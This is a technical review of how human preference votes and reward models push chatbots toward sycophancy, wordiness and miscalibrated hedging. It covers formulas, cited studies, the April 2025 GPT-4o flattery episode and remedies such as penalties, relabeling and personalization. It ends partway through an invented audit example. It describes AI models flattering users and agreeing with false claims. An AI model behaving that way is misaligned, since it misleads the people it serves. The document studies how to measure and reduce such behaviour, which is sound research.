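Many pairs were tied on agreeableness. Among the rest, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this is harmless, because agreeing with a valid claim is accurate. The +23.4 for Chatbot Arena is worrying, because voters favored agreement even when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The answers in these uncontrolled pairs also differ in length and quality, which may explain part of any gap. People chose the sycophantic answer only about half the time on the controlled pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

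### From votes to rewards

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, works out when a lean like this reaches the reward model. The theory concerns prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. A mixed pair has one answer that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it. If *p* is the chance that a randomly chosen rater picks the agreeing answer, the mixed-pair bias statistic for the prompt is:

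B = average over mixed pairs of ln(p / (1 − p))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds are differences in score, so their average over all mixed pairs is the mean score of the agreeing answers minus the mean score of the correcting ones. If the model describes the raters exactly and the reward model has learned their choices perfectly, B equals the reward gap. B is positive when agreeing answers get higher reward on average and negative when correcting answers do.

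Agreeing answers can have an average win rate above 50% even when B is negative. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of beating any correction, while the tenth is absurd and has a 1% chance. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, which gives a B of −0.09, so the average reward is slightly lower for agreement.

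Real preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version that allows for error. If all win rates on mixed pairs, actual and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the best-fitting reward model's predictions are off by ε on average, then:

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If win rates are between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the last term is 0.22. The reward is then certain to favor agreement if B is above 0.22, which corresponds to a win rate of about 56%.

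A reward model can be biased toward agreeing with users on both sides of an argument, so balancing a dataset politically, with as many left-wing prompts as right-wing ones, may not remove the bias.

### From rewards to behavior

The next step is training a chatbot on the scores. Shapira and colleagues analyze an idealized version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the optimization. The change in how often the chatbot agrees is:

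change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

*A* is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, and both the covariance and the average are over the answers the chatbot gave before training. Agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. For weak optimization, the change is approximately β × Cov(A, r), so its sign depends only on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher mean score.

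For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction:

| Agreement before training | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% |

The same reward does far less damage to a chatbot that rarely agrees with false claims before training, because there are few answers for training to amplify that agree with them.

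With strong optimization, a few extreme scores can reverse training's effect on agreement. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. Agreeing answers have the higher mean score, and training with β = 0.5 makes agreement more common. With β = 2, the few high-scoring corrections dominate and agreement falls. An auditor should look at the highest scores in each group as well as the means.

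A similar result holds for best-of-N selection, in which the chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Agreement increases if agreeing answers are overrepresented near the top of the ranking, and a larger N puts more weight on the very top.

### Testing the theory on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested three open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's earlier answer. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave the supportive answers a higher average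 score.

The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model, which had no instructions to agree or correct. A larger N led to more agreement on prompts where the reward had favored agreement, and less on the others. This result supports the link between the reward gap and behavior. It may also explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results with Claude 2's reward model, where best-of-N selection reduced some forms of sycophancy.

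Shapira and colleagues collected no human votes, so their experiment can't show whether the reward models favor agreement on those prompts because raters did or because the models learned something the raters never intended. Tone is another possible cause, since the researchers didn't control for it and answers written to support the user probably sound more encouraging. Some of the prompts have no factual answer. In one, the user asks the chatbot for its favorite color and suggests blue, so giving agreement a higher score isn't an error.

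People's votes on the same mixed pairs would show how much of the gap comes from raters. If B is 0.4 for people and the reward model's gap is 0.6, raters account for 0.4 and the model excess is 0.2. With three votes per pair, an analyst can't calculate B by taking each pair's log-odds separately, because a unanimous vote gives infinite log-odds. A logistic regression over all the pairs, with a random effect for each pair, avoids this.

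### Deference or the rater's own opinion?

Raters could favor agreement out of deference, choosing whatever supports the person asking even if they hold a different view. They could also be choosing the answer that matches their own opinion, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that egocentric bias may lead raters to endorse such answers. When a rater shares the user's misconception, deference and self-agreement produce the same vote.

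Separating the two requires knowing what the raters think. A project can ask each rater about the claim, preferably in an earlier session so that the question doesn't influence the vote, and then compare raters who share the user's view with those who hold the opposite one. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Raters | Win rate of the agreeing answer | Log-odds | Made up of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the user's view | 75% | 1.10 | Deference + self-agreement |
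| Hold the opposite view | 55% | 0.20 | Deference − self-agreement |

Deference is half the sum of the log-odds, or 0.65, and self-agreement is half the difference, or 0.45. With 200 independent labels in each group, both figures have a margin of error of about 0.21. The calculation assumes that an opinion shifts the log-odds equally in either direction. Raters with no opinion can be used to check this, since they should pick the agreeing answer about 66% of the time.

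The 0.65 also includes anything else that makes the agreeing answers better, such as clearer writing. To measure this, the project can show raters the same answers with the user's opinion removed from the prompt. (Gaebler and colleagues similarly test whether a chatbot's agreement is sincere by removing the opinion and seeing whether its answer changes.) The answers have to avoid phrases such as "you're right" so that they fit both prompts. If the answer that agreed with the user still wins 67% of the time among raters who share its view and 45% among those who don't, the average log-odds are 0.25. Quality then accounts for 0.25 of the 0.65, leaving 0.40 for deference.

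Recruiting better-informed raters would remove much of the self-agreement but leave the deference. With the win rates in the table, a panel picks the agreeing answer 75% of the time if every rater shares the misconception, and 57% of the time if 10% do.

When people rate answers to their own prompts, every rater shares the user's view by definition. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophantic reward models than having other people rate the answers. They haven't tested this, and comparing datasets is inconclusive. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, and they favored agreement with invalid moral claims much more than raters in the other two datasets did. But many Community Alignment raters also started their own conversations, and that dataset shows almost no preference for agreement. A direct test would have the prompt's author and several other people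 judge the same mixed pairs.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

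The tests before the release missed the problem for a similar reason. If users like flattery, flattery will raise a model's score on a test of whether users like it. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy.

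OpenAI's account is good evidence that user feedback can favor flattery, in a setting where users rate responses to their own prompts. It is weaker evidence of how much those ratings contributed to the update's sycophancy, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the new signal. The account also shows that sources of feedback can differ, since the primary reward signal had been working against sycophancy.

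### How much flattery comes from preferences?

Even if raters favor agreement, training on their choices may not be the main reason a chatbot flatters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy on three benchmarks after each training stage of three open language models. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 points. The average change across all nine was 0.3 points.

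These results are compatible with raters sharing a preference for sycophancy. The preference data for all three models favored it, since the chosen answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. The effect on the models was small, perhaps because they had little left to learn. The example answers used in fine-tuning could also contain older preferences, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Many were written by commercial language models that had already been through preference training. The three models are also fairly small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

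Flattery can also enter after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph description of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. They also trained versions of a small model with an AI judge told to value qualities such as supportiveness, which the judge's instructions sometimes defined as validating the user's views. These versions agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than versions trained to value the opposite qualities. A team whose chatbot flatters users should therefore check the reward model and the votes before blaming its raters.

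### When liking warmth is reasonable

People are entitled to like a warm answer. Someone who has just failed a driving test may want sympathy before advice, and a rater who prefers the sympathetic reply hasn't made a mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept this and count agreement as sycophancy only when the situation calls for correction or qualification. But they also cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

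Whether raters' preference for agreement is a problem depends first on whether the user is right. If raters favor agreement with valid claims but not with invalid ones, their preference is mostly for accuracy. An audit should therefore report results for valid and invalid claims separately, as in the table above. If most of the claims in its training data are valid, a reward model may still learn the simpler rule that agreement is good.

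For false claims, the auditor can separate tone from content by writing four answers: a warm and a cool version of both the agreement and the correction. Suppose warmth adds 0.6 to the log-odds that raters prefer an answer, and agreement adds 0.1. The warm correction beats the cool agreement 62% of the time, so a chatbot could give raters most of what they want without misleading anyone. If the two effects are swapped, the warm correction wins only 38% of the time, and raters are rewarding agreement with the false claim.

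Raters who prefer a response that agrees with a user's false claim may not know that the claim is false. To find out, a project can give half the raters a reliable explanation of the facts before they vote. If those raters switch to the correction, ignorance was the cause, and better-informed raters or access to sources would help. If they still choose agreement, they prefer it despite knowing that the claim is false. More preference data won't settle whether a chatbot should follow that preference, because the disagreement is then about the standard for a good response.

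Later judgments are also informative. A user who likes being told their business plan is brilliant may feel differently after three months of losses. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. If users still value warm answers after seeing the consequences, that is a good reason to keep them.

### Three kinds of hedging

With hedging, the shared preference often runs the other way, and raters may punish a feature that a developer wants. But "hedging" covers at least three different things. Suppose a user asks when an old bridge opened:

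| Kind | Example | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated uncertainty | "Probably 1931, but I'm not certain." | When answers with this wording are wrong more often than firm ones |
| Evasion | "A local historian could tell you." | When the chatbot has no good answer to give |
| Vagueness | "It has served the town for generations." | Rarely, if the user asked for a date |

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters in preference datasets were biased against expressions of uncertainty. In one of the paper's experiments, 25 people saw the opening words of an AI's answers to obscure questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on answers that expressed certainty about 90% of the time, and on plain statements such as "The answer is" nearly as often. When the AI expressed doubt, they chose to look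 up the answer about 90% of the time. Training that replaces expressions of doubt with plain statements therefore removes a warning that people act on and makes the answers sound certain.

Later work shows that the dislike of hedging varies from one dataset to another. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each of these features changed an answer's win rate, with length held constant:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
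|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 point, not significant |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |

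The HH-RLHF feature combines uncertainty with evasion, so we can't tell from the −14 which of the two raters disliked. PRISM's raters marked down both firm opinions and refusals to take a position. They may have wanted a chatbot to discuss a controversial subject without taking sides or backing out. That would explain why substantive information in reply to questions about abortion raised the win rate by 11 points, and why a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9.

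None of these figures measures how raters respond to calibrated uncertainty about facts, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. Fein and colleagues did use such questions to test reward models. They proposed that a direct correct answer should rank first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. The reward models violated this order by scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. The researchers also attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward models favored high confidence mainly on questions they could answer correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for the best of the five models and almost zero for the worst.

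AI judges may have the opposite bias and prefer hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a dataset in which GPT-4V rated answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be" and "could be". Hedging may be more appropriate for a blurry picture than for a question about a capital city, so the result isn't directly comparable with the human data. Still, a team that mixes human and AI labels could be training on opposite preferences about hedging.

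Hedging also has to target wrong answers to help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people accepted or rejected an AI's answers. When the researchers added hedges only to the wrong answers, people's acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct answers hardly changed. When the AI decided where to hedge, 31% of the hedged answers were correct, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the wrong answers it didn't hedge rose from 56% to 62%, though this part of the experiment was too small to give firm results.

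Raters who don't know when the bridge opened can't tell whether a hedge on "1931" is a useful warning or needless doubt. They can only like or dislike hedges in general, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn that general preference. To teach a reward model where hedges belong, a project needs to use questions with known answers and either show raters those answers or set the labels directly from them.

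## Choosing a remedy, and what the wrong one does

A team whose chatbot is too wordy might penalize length, change the labels or train a personalized reward model. Any of these can do harm if it addresses the wrong cause.

| Cause | Remedy that fits | What the other remedies do |
|---|---|---|
| Model excess | Retrain on controlled pairs, or subtract the excess from the score | Relabeling overrules raters who were right. Personalization can give every user the same excess. |
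| Shared preference that conflicts with the developer's standard | Relabel the affected pairs, or penalize the feature | Fitting the raters more closely copies the preference more faithfully. Personalization delivers it to each user. |
| Rater heterogeneity | Personalize, offer a choice of styles, or average the scores of different types of rater | A uniform penalty shortens answers for people who want detail. Pooled training can favor an answer that few people like best. |
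| Unstable labels | Add a tie option, clarify the instructions, or give the labels less weight | Personalization fits noise. A majority vote turns guesses into firm labels. |

A shared preference needs no remedy if the developer doesn't object to it. If the problem has several causes, each remedy should be only as strong as its part of the problem requires.

### Removing what the reward model added

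Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models to try to remove the excess they had measured. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as vagueness, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They then trained the models to prefer the original winner to this altered loser, mixing in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena so that the new data wouldn't consist only of rewritten text.

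Averaged over the five features, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. But the averages hide two features that got worse:

| Feature | Reward models' skew before retraining | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Well above people's | −22.8 points |
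| Jargon | 27 points above people's | −17.1 points |
| Length | 26 points above people's | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | +3.8 points |
| Structure | About the same as people's | +4.7 points |

Retraining helped with the three features that the reward models had favored more than people did, but did harm with the other two. The answer with the feature loses in every added pair, so retraining weakens the model's preference for that feature even if the preference already matches people's. A team should first compare the reward model with people, retrain only on features the model favors more than people do, and stop once it no longer does. It could also label the new pairs according to people's votes. If 39% of votes on controlled pairs go to the longer answer, the longer answer would win 39% of the added comparisons instead of none.

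Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, built training pairs to reduce length bias in a reward model. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won and used GPT-4o-mini to write versions with the same meaning but a different length, and others with the same length but different content. They called a pair length-biased if changing only the length reversed a reward model's choice in more than half of the comparisons, and 47% of pairs met this definition. For these pairs, they trained the reward model to choose the originally shorter answer when the lengths matched. They also trained it to prefer original answers to worse versions of the same length.

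A language model trained with the corrected reward model wrote answers about 45% shorter, and its length-adjusted win rate against Llama 2 rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The reward model's own accuracy rose from 25% to 49% on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had chosen a much shorter answer, and from 49% to 51% on RewardBench. Guessing would score about 50% on both. The retraining clearly removed the preference for length, but these tests don't show that the reward model learned to recognize better content instead.

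Kim and colleagues also diagnosed bias using only the reward model's choices, without human votes on the altered pairs. Their method treats any sensitivity to length as a bias, even if raters share it.

Teams can also correct scores without retraining. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fit a smooth curve to a reward model's scores as a function of answer length, then subtract the curve:

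corrected score = original score − typical score for answers of that length

Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the method raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.11 points, though individual models ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 9. A fixed penalty per character raised it by an average of 2.18 points.

The method assumes that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones. If raters do prefer longer answers, the method removes that preference along with the reward model's excess. In the earlier example, raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time and the reward model gives it a 75% chance, so the right amount to subtract is the difference between the two in log-odds, 0.69. Subtracting the model's entire preference for the longer answer, 1.10, would lower that chance to 50%, moving it from 15 points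 above the raters' rate to 10 points below it.

### Overruling the raters

If the reward model accurately reproduces its raters' preferences, it has no added bias to remove. A developer who objects to those preferences has to change either the labels or the score.

Movva and colleagues changed labels. In LMArena's data, refusing the user's request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering an answer's win rate by 31 points. The researchers read pairs in which this feature was especially strong and found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. A reward model with 3 billion parameters trained on the votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%.

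The researchers then swapped the winner and loser in the pairs with the strongest values of the feature. After 1,000 swaps, safety accuracy reached 46.2%, while accuracy on other subjects, such as math and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. The researchers also recalculated LMArena's ratings with swapped labels. The ratings of 16 of 30 language models changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

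A team has to read the pairs before swapping their labels. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability wasn't relevant to these prompts. Hostility to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. Swapping the labels would teach a chatbot to bring up sustainability when nobody had asked. Adding pairs in which sustainability is relevant would be better, because the reward model could then learn when it belongs in an answer.

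Before relabeling, someone also has to decide that the raters are wrong. Reliable sources can settle whether a user's factual claim is false. Whether a chatbot should help with a dangerous request depends on the law and the developer's safety policy, and a voter who wanted the help wasn't mistaken about what they wanted. LMArena voters also favored answers with sexual content. A company may forbid such answers as a product decision, but that doesn't show the voters made an error. For length and formatting, there is usually no better authority than readers, so relabeling would only replace their taste with the developer's.

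In practice, the developer makes all these decisions. They are easier to check if the developer writes down the rule before looking at which labels it would change, has people with relevant knowledge review a sample, and keeps the original labels.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes changing the score instead. On prompts in which the user states a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from answers that agree:

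corrected score = r − λA

*A* is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is:

λ = max(0, ln(m₁ / m₀) / β)

Here β is the strength of the optimization, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers the chatbot gave before training, and m₀ is the same average over the correcting answers. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting answer, λ is 0.5 and cancels the advantage exactly.

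The penalty also depends on extreme scores. In the earlier case, all agreeing answers score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 5. The formula gives a penalty of 0.79 when β = 0.5, but zero when β = 2, because training then already reduces agreement.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the trained chatbot's answers less than any other way of preventing an increase in agreement on a prompt. Calculating a penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts containing false beliefs. They haven't tested whether their minimal correction does less unintended harm than cruder ones, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

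The penalty is designed only to prevent an increase in sycophancy, so a chatbot that agreed with 30% of false claims before preference training will still agree with 30% afterward. In the models that *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested, nearly all the sycophancy arose before preference training, so the penalty would have left most of it in place. The penalty also requires software that can tell when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. Optimization can exploit that software's mistakes, for example by favoring answers that hint at agreement without stating it.

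### One correction for every prompt

When people want different lengths for good reasons, treating length as a bias makes the reward model less accurate. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) compared two uniform corrections with one that depends on the prompt. One uniform correction balances the training data by length. The other, ODIN, trains separate scores for length and quality, then uses only the quality score.

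Their own method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps both scores and learns from the prompt how much length should count:

score = quality score + w(prompt) × length score

The researchers divided the test pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral ones:

| Correction | Overall accuracy | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 19% | 64% |
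| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30% | 47% |

The uniform corrections more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs. This comparison probably exaggerates the damage, because Bu and colleagues divided the pairs by comparing the winner's length with the loser's. If the longer answer won most of the length-sensitive pairs, a reward model that favors length will do well on them automatically. On overall accuracy, which is a fairer measure, ALBM scored 4 to 5 points higher than the uniform corrections but only 1 point higher than no correction.

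They also trained language models with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the answers. ALBM's answers beat those from the uncorrected reward model in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%. ODIN's answers won 28% and lost 31%. ALBM's answers were also the longest of the three corrected sets, which may have helped them win. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested language models as judges, including GPT-4o, length was one of the two features on which the judges differed most from people.

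Adapting to the prompt doesn't help when two people ask the same question but want answers of different lengths. For the necklace question, *w* takes a single value, so an answer gets the same score whether the person wants a quick suggestion or a full guide. Serving both people requires knowing who is asking or letting them choose.

### When one bias replaces another

A length penalty can shorten answers as intended and still make a chatbot worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with this reward:

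reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

A token is a word or part of a word. They used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each, and measured other features besides length:

| Measure | No penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
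| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a team that checked only length and that test would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and quiz accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change in both.

Hedging may be part of the explanation. At λ = 8, each token lowers an answer's score by 0.08 points, so the roughly nine tokens in "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lower it by about 0.7. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that reduces an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 33%. Removing such phrases is the easiest way to shorten an answer without losing any facts. This would explain the higher confidence, but not the whole drop in accuracy.

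The penalty may also have been unnecessary. Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, already chose correct answers to math problems less often when those answers were long.

A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the prompt and the language model. But in the training experiment, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

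Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such side effects, because training moves the chatbot toward answers that may be rare in the test set. The researchers prove this by constructing four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results, differing only in the language model at the start of training. Training succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, shifts the bias to another feature in a third and overcorrects in the last. The test results would still be identical even if the testers knew the true quality of every answer.

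When Lamparth and colleagues retested the score correction from Huang and colleagues on five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04 on a general set of prompts. But these correlations were calculated across answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected models favored shorter ones. On school math problems, all five favored longer ones. Using the corrected scores to select the best of several answers improved the length-adjusted win rate in two settings and worsened it in two others.

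Researchers who reviewed 30 published corrections found that none had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without causing another. Twelve had evidence of an improvement after optimization, but no measurements of side effects on other features. The researchers recommend testing a correction with best-of-N selection or a short training run, starting from at least two different language models, and then comparing accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy with and without the correction. These tests can still miss a bias that shifts to a feature nobody measured.

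### Why pooled votes can favor the middle

A team can also do harm by ignoring differences between raters. If it pools their votes, the reward model learns to rank answers by Borda count, which is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer to an alternative drawn from the dataset.

The reason lies in how the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes. If it predicts too low an average win rate for an answer, raising that answer's score improves the fit. If the prediction is too high, lowering the score does. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the adjustments stop when, for every answer *y*:

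average over alternatives y′ of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))) = Borda count of y

The left side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda count must get a higher score.

This ranking can differ from the ranking by average score across people. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of rater who judge summaries:

| Type of rater | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
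| A, strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B, strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C, slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score. But in comparisons with the long summary, type A picks the medium one 4.7% of the time and types B and C each pick it 73.1% of the time, for an average of 50.3%. It also beats the short summary 50.3% of the time. The short and long summaries tie, so the medium summary has the highest Borda count.

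The medium summary wins because win rates compress strong preferences. Type A scores the long summary 3 points higher than the medium one, which moves A's choices 45 percentage points away from an even split. Types B and C each prefer the medium summary by 1 point, which moves each type's choices 23 percentage points the other way. A's preference is three times as strong as B's or C's but has only about twice the effect.

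A reward model fitted to these votes would score the medium summary only 0.013 higher than the others. Light training on such scores would hardly change what a chatbot writes. But best-of-N selection would choose a medium summary whenever one was available, because it picks the highest score however small the lead.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even though nobody's preferences change. They also estimated how much each group of respondents liked each option in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. Changing the mix of alternatives could reorder the options in 306 questions and change the top option in 136.

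Average scores are not obviously a better target. A score difference of 4 means that type A picks the long summary over the short one 98% of the time. Type A might care a great deal about length, or might only choose very consistently. Averaging scores gives careful raters more influence than careless ones, and decisive raters more than hesitant ones. A developer could reasonably prefer the Borda count because it limits how much any one rater can affect the result. Shirali and colleagues call the choice a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

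A team that wants average scores can train a reward model for each type of rater, average the models' scores and relabel the data using those averages. This requires knowing who gave each label. It also leaves type A with some short summaries and type B with some long ones, because everyone still uses the same chatbot.

An earlier experiment found a similar problem in generated text. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two people who rate coffee, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. A model that treats them as one person learns to serve it lukewarm. For the experiment, the researchers simulated two raters of sentences, one who liked sentences of up to 20 tokens and one who liked sentences of 30 to 50. They trained a language model on 32,768 comparisons, each judged by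 one of the two raters at random, without recording which rater had judged it.

The trained model often wrote medium-length sentences, which neither simulated rater favored. When a single simulated rater liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both, so the problem came from combining two raters' votes, not from having two favored lengths.

The Borda count probably doesn't explain this result, because the choice rates that Dumoulin and colleagues report imply that short sentences would beat medium ones about 60% of the time in the pooled votes. But the language model was first trained on sentences of every length up to about 50 tokens, so it could already write medium ones. The opposing votes may have largely canceled out and left that behavior in place. The researchers could tell the two raters apart without identifiers in a simple version of the coffee example, but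 the same approach failed with sentences.

### Personalizing a bias or noise

Personalization fits scores to each rater's choices, so it can't remove a preference that all the raters share. Suppose raters favor answers that agree with a user's false claim by 0.4 in log-odds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 95% of raters then favor such answers by between 0.2 and 0.6. A perfectly personalized reward model would still favor them for practically everyone, especially for the raters whose preference is strongest.

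A reward model's bias can also persist because two features tend to occur together. If jargon usually accompanies expertise in the training data, each rater's choices will make jargon look useful, even for raters who dislike it. Fitting a separate term for every rater then reproduces the error in each term.

When labels are unstable, personalization can treat noise as differences between people. If every rater has a 60% chance of picking the longer answer in each comparison, some will seem to prefer short answers by chance. A system fitted to each rater's labels alone would send those raters short answers, and its predictions for them would be right 40% of the time instead of 60%. Shrinking each rater's estimate toward the group average reduces this problem.

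Majority votes can also turn guesses into preference labels. Three raters who guess will always produce a majority if they can't choose a tie, and the reward model is then trained on that majority as if it were a real preference. A tie option prevents many of these labels, and giving less weight to pairs on which raters contradict themselves limits the effect of the rest. There is less evidence for these remedies than for length corrections.

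One compromise is to personalize only a few harmless features. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues personalized the feature on which raters differed most, paragraphs versus bulleted lists. They fitted a shared model to the half of the raters with the fewest labels. For each of the other raters, they estimated a personal slope for that feature from between 1 and 16 conversations, shrinking it toward the shared value. The rest of the model, including its response to political content, stayed the same for everyone.

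With 16 conversations per rater, the AUC (the same measure as AUROC) for predicting new choices between answers improved by up to 1.1%. When the researchers had only a few conversations, choosing those with the clearest contrast between paragraphs and lists gave larger gains than choosing at random.

Movva and colleagues accept that methods that personalize everything may predict choices better, but they prefer to know what is being personalized. They cite earlier warnings that unrestricted personalization can create echo chambers or fail to give users what they say they want. Limiting personalization appears to sacrifice little accuracy on this dataset so far, because Eldagla and colleagues gained none there from personalizing a much larger set of preferences. That could change with better methods or more labels per person.

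Developers still have to decide which features are harmless, and the answer may depend on the setting. Someone who likes short answers loses little by getting one about necklaces, but could miss a warning when asking about combining two medicines.

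## One audit worked through with numbers

This example uses invented figures. Four teams each train a reward model on their own raters' choices, and in all four datasets raters prefer the longer answer in 62% of ordinary comparisons. Each team then builds 400 controlled pairs in which the longer answer adds only padding, such as repeated points and wordy introductions.

Each team picks 40 raters at random from the pool that labeled its training data. Two of them judge each pair, and one of them judges it again two weeks later. Each rater gives 20 first-round labels and 10 repeats, for totals of 800 and 400. To keep the arithmetic simple, raters can't call a tie.

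| Team | Raters' win rate for padding | Model's average probability for padding | Same-rater agreement | Different-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
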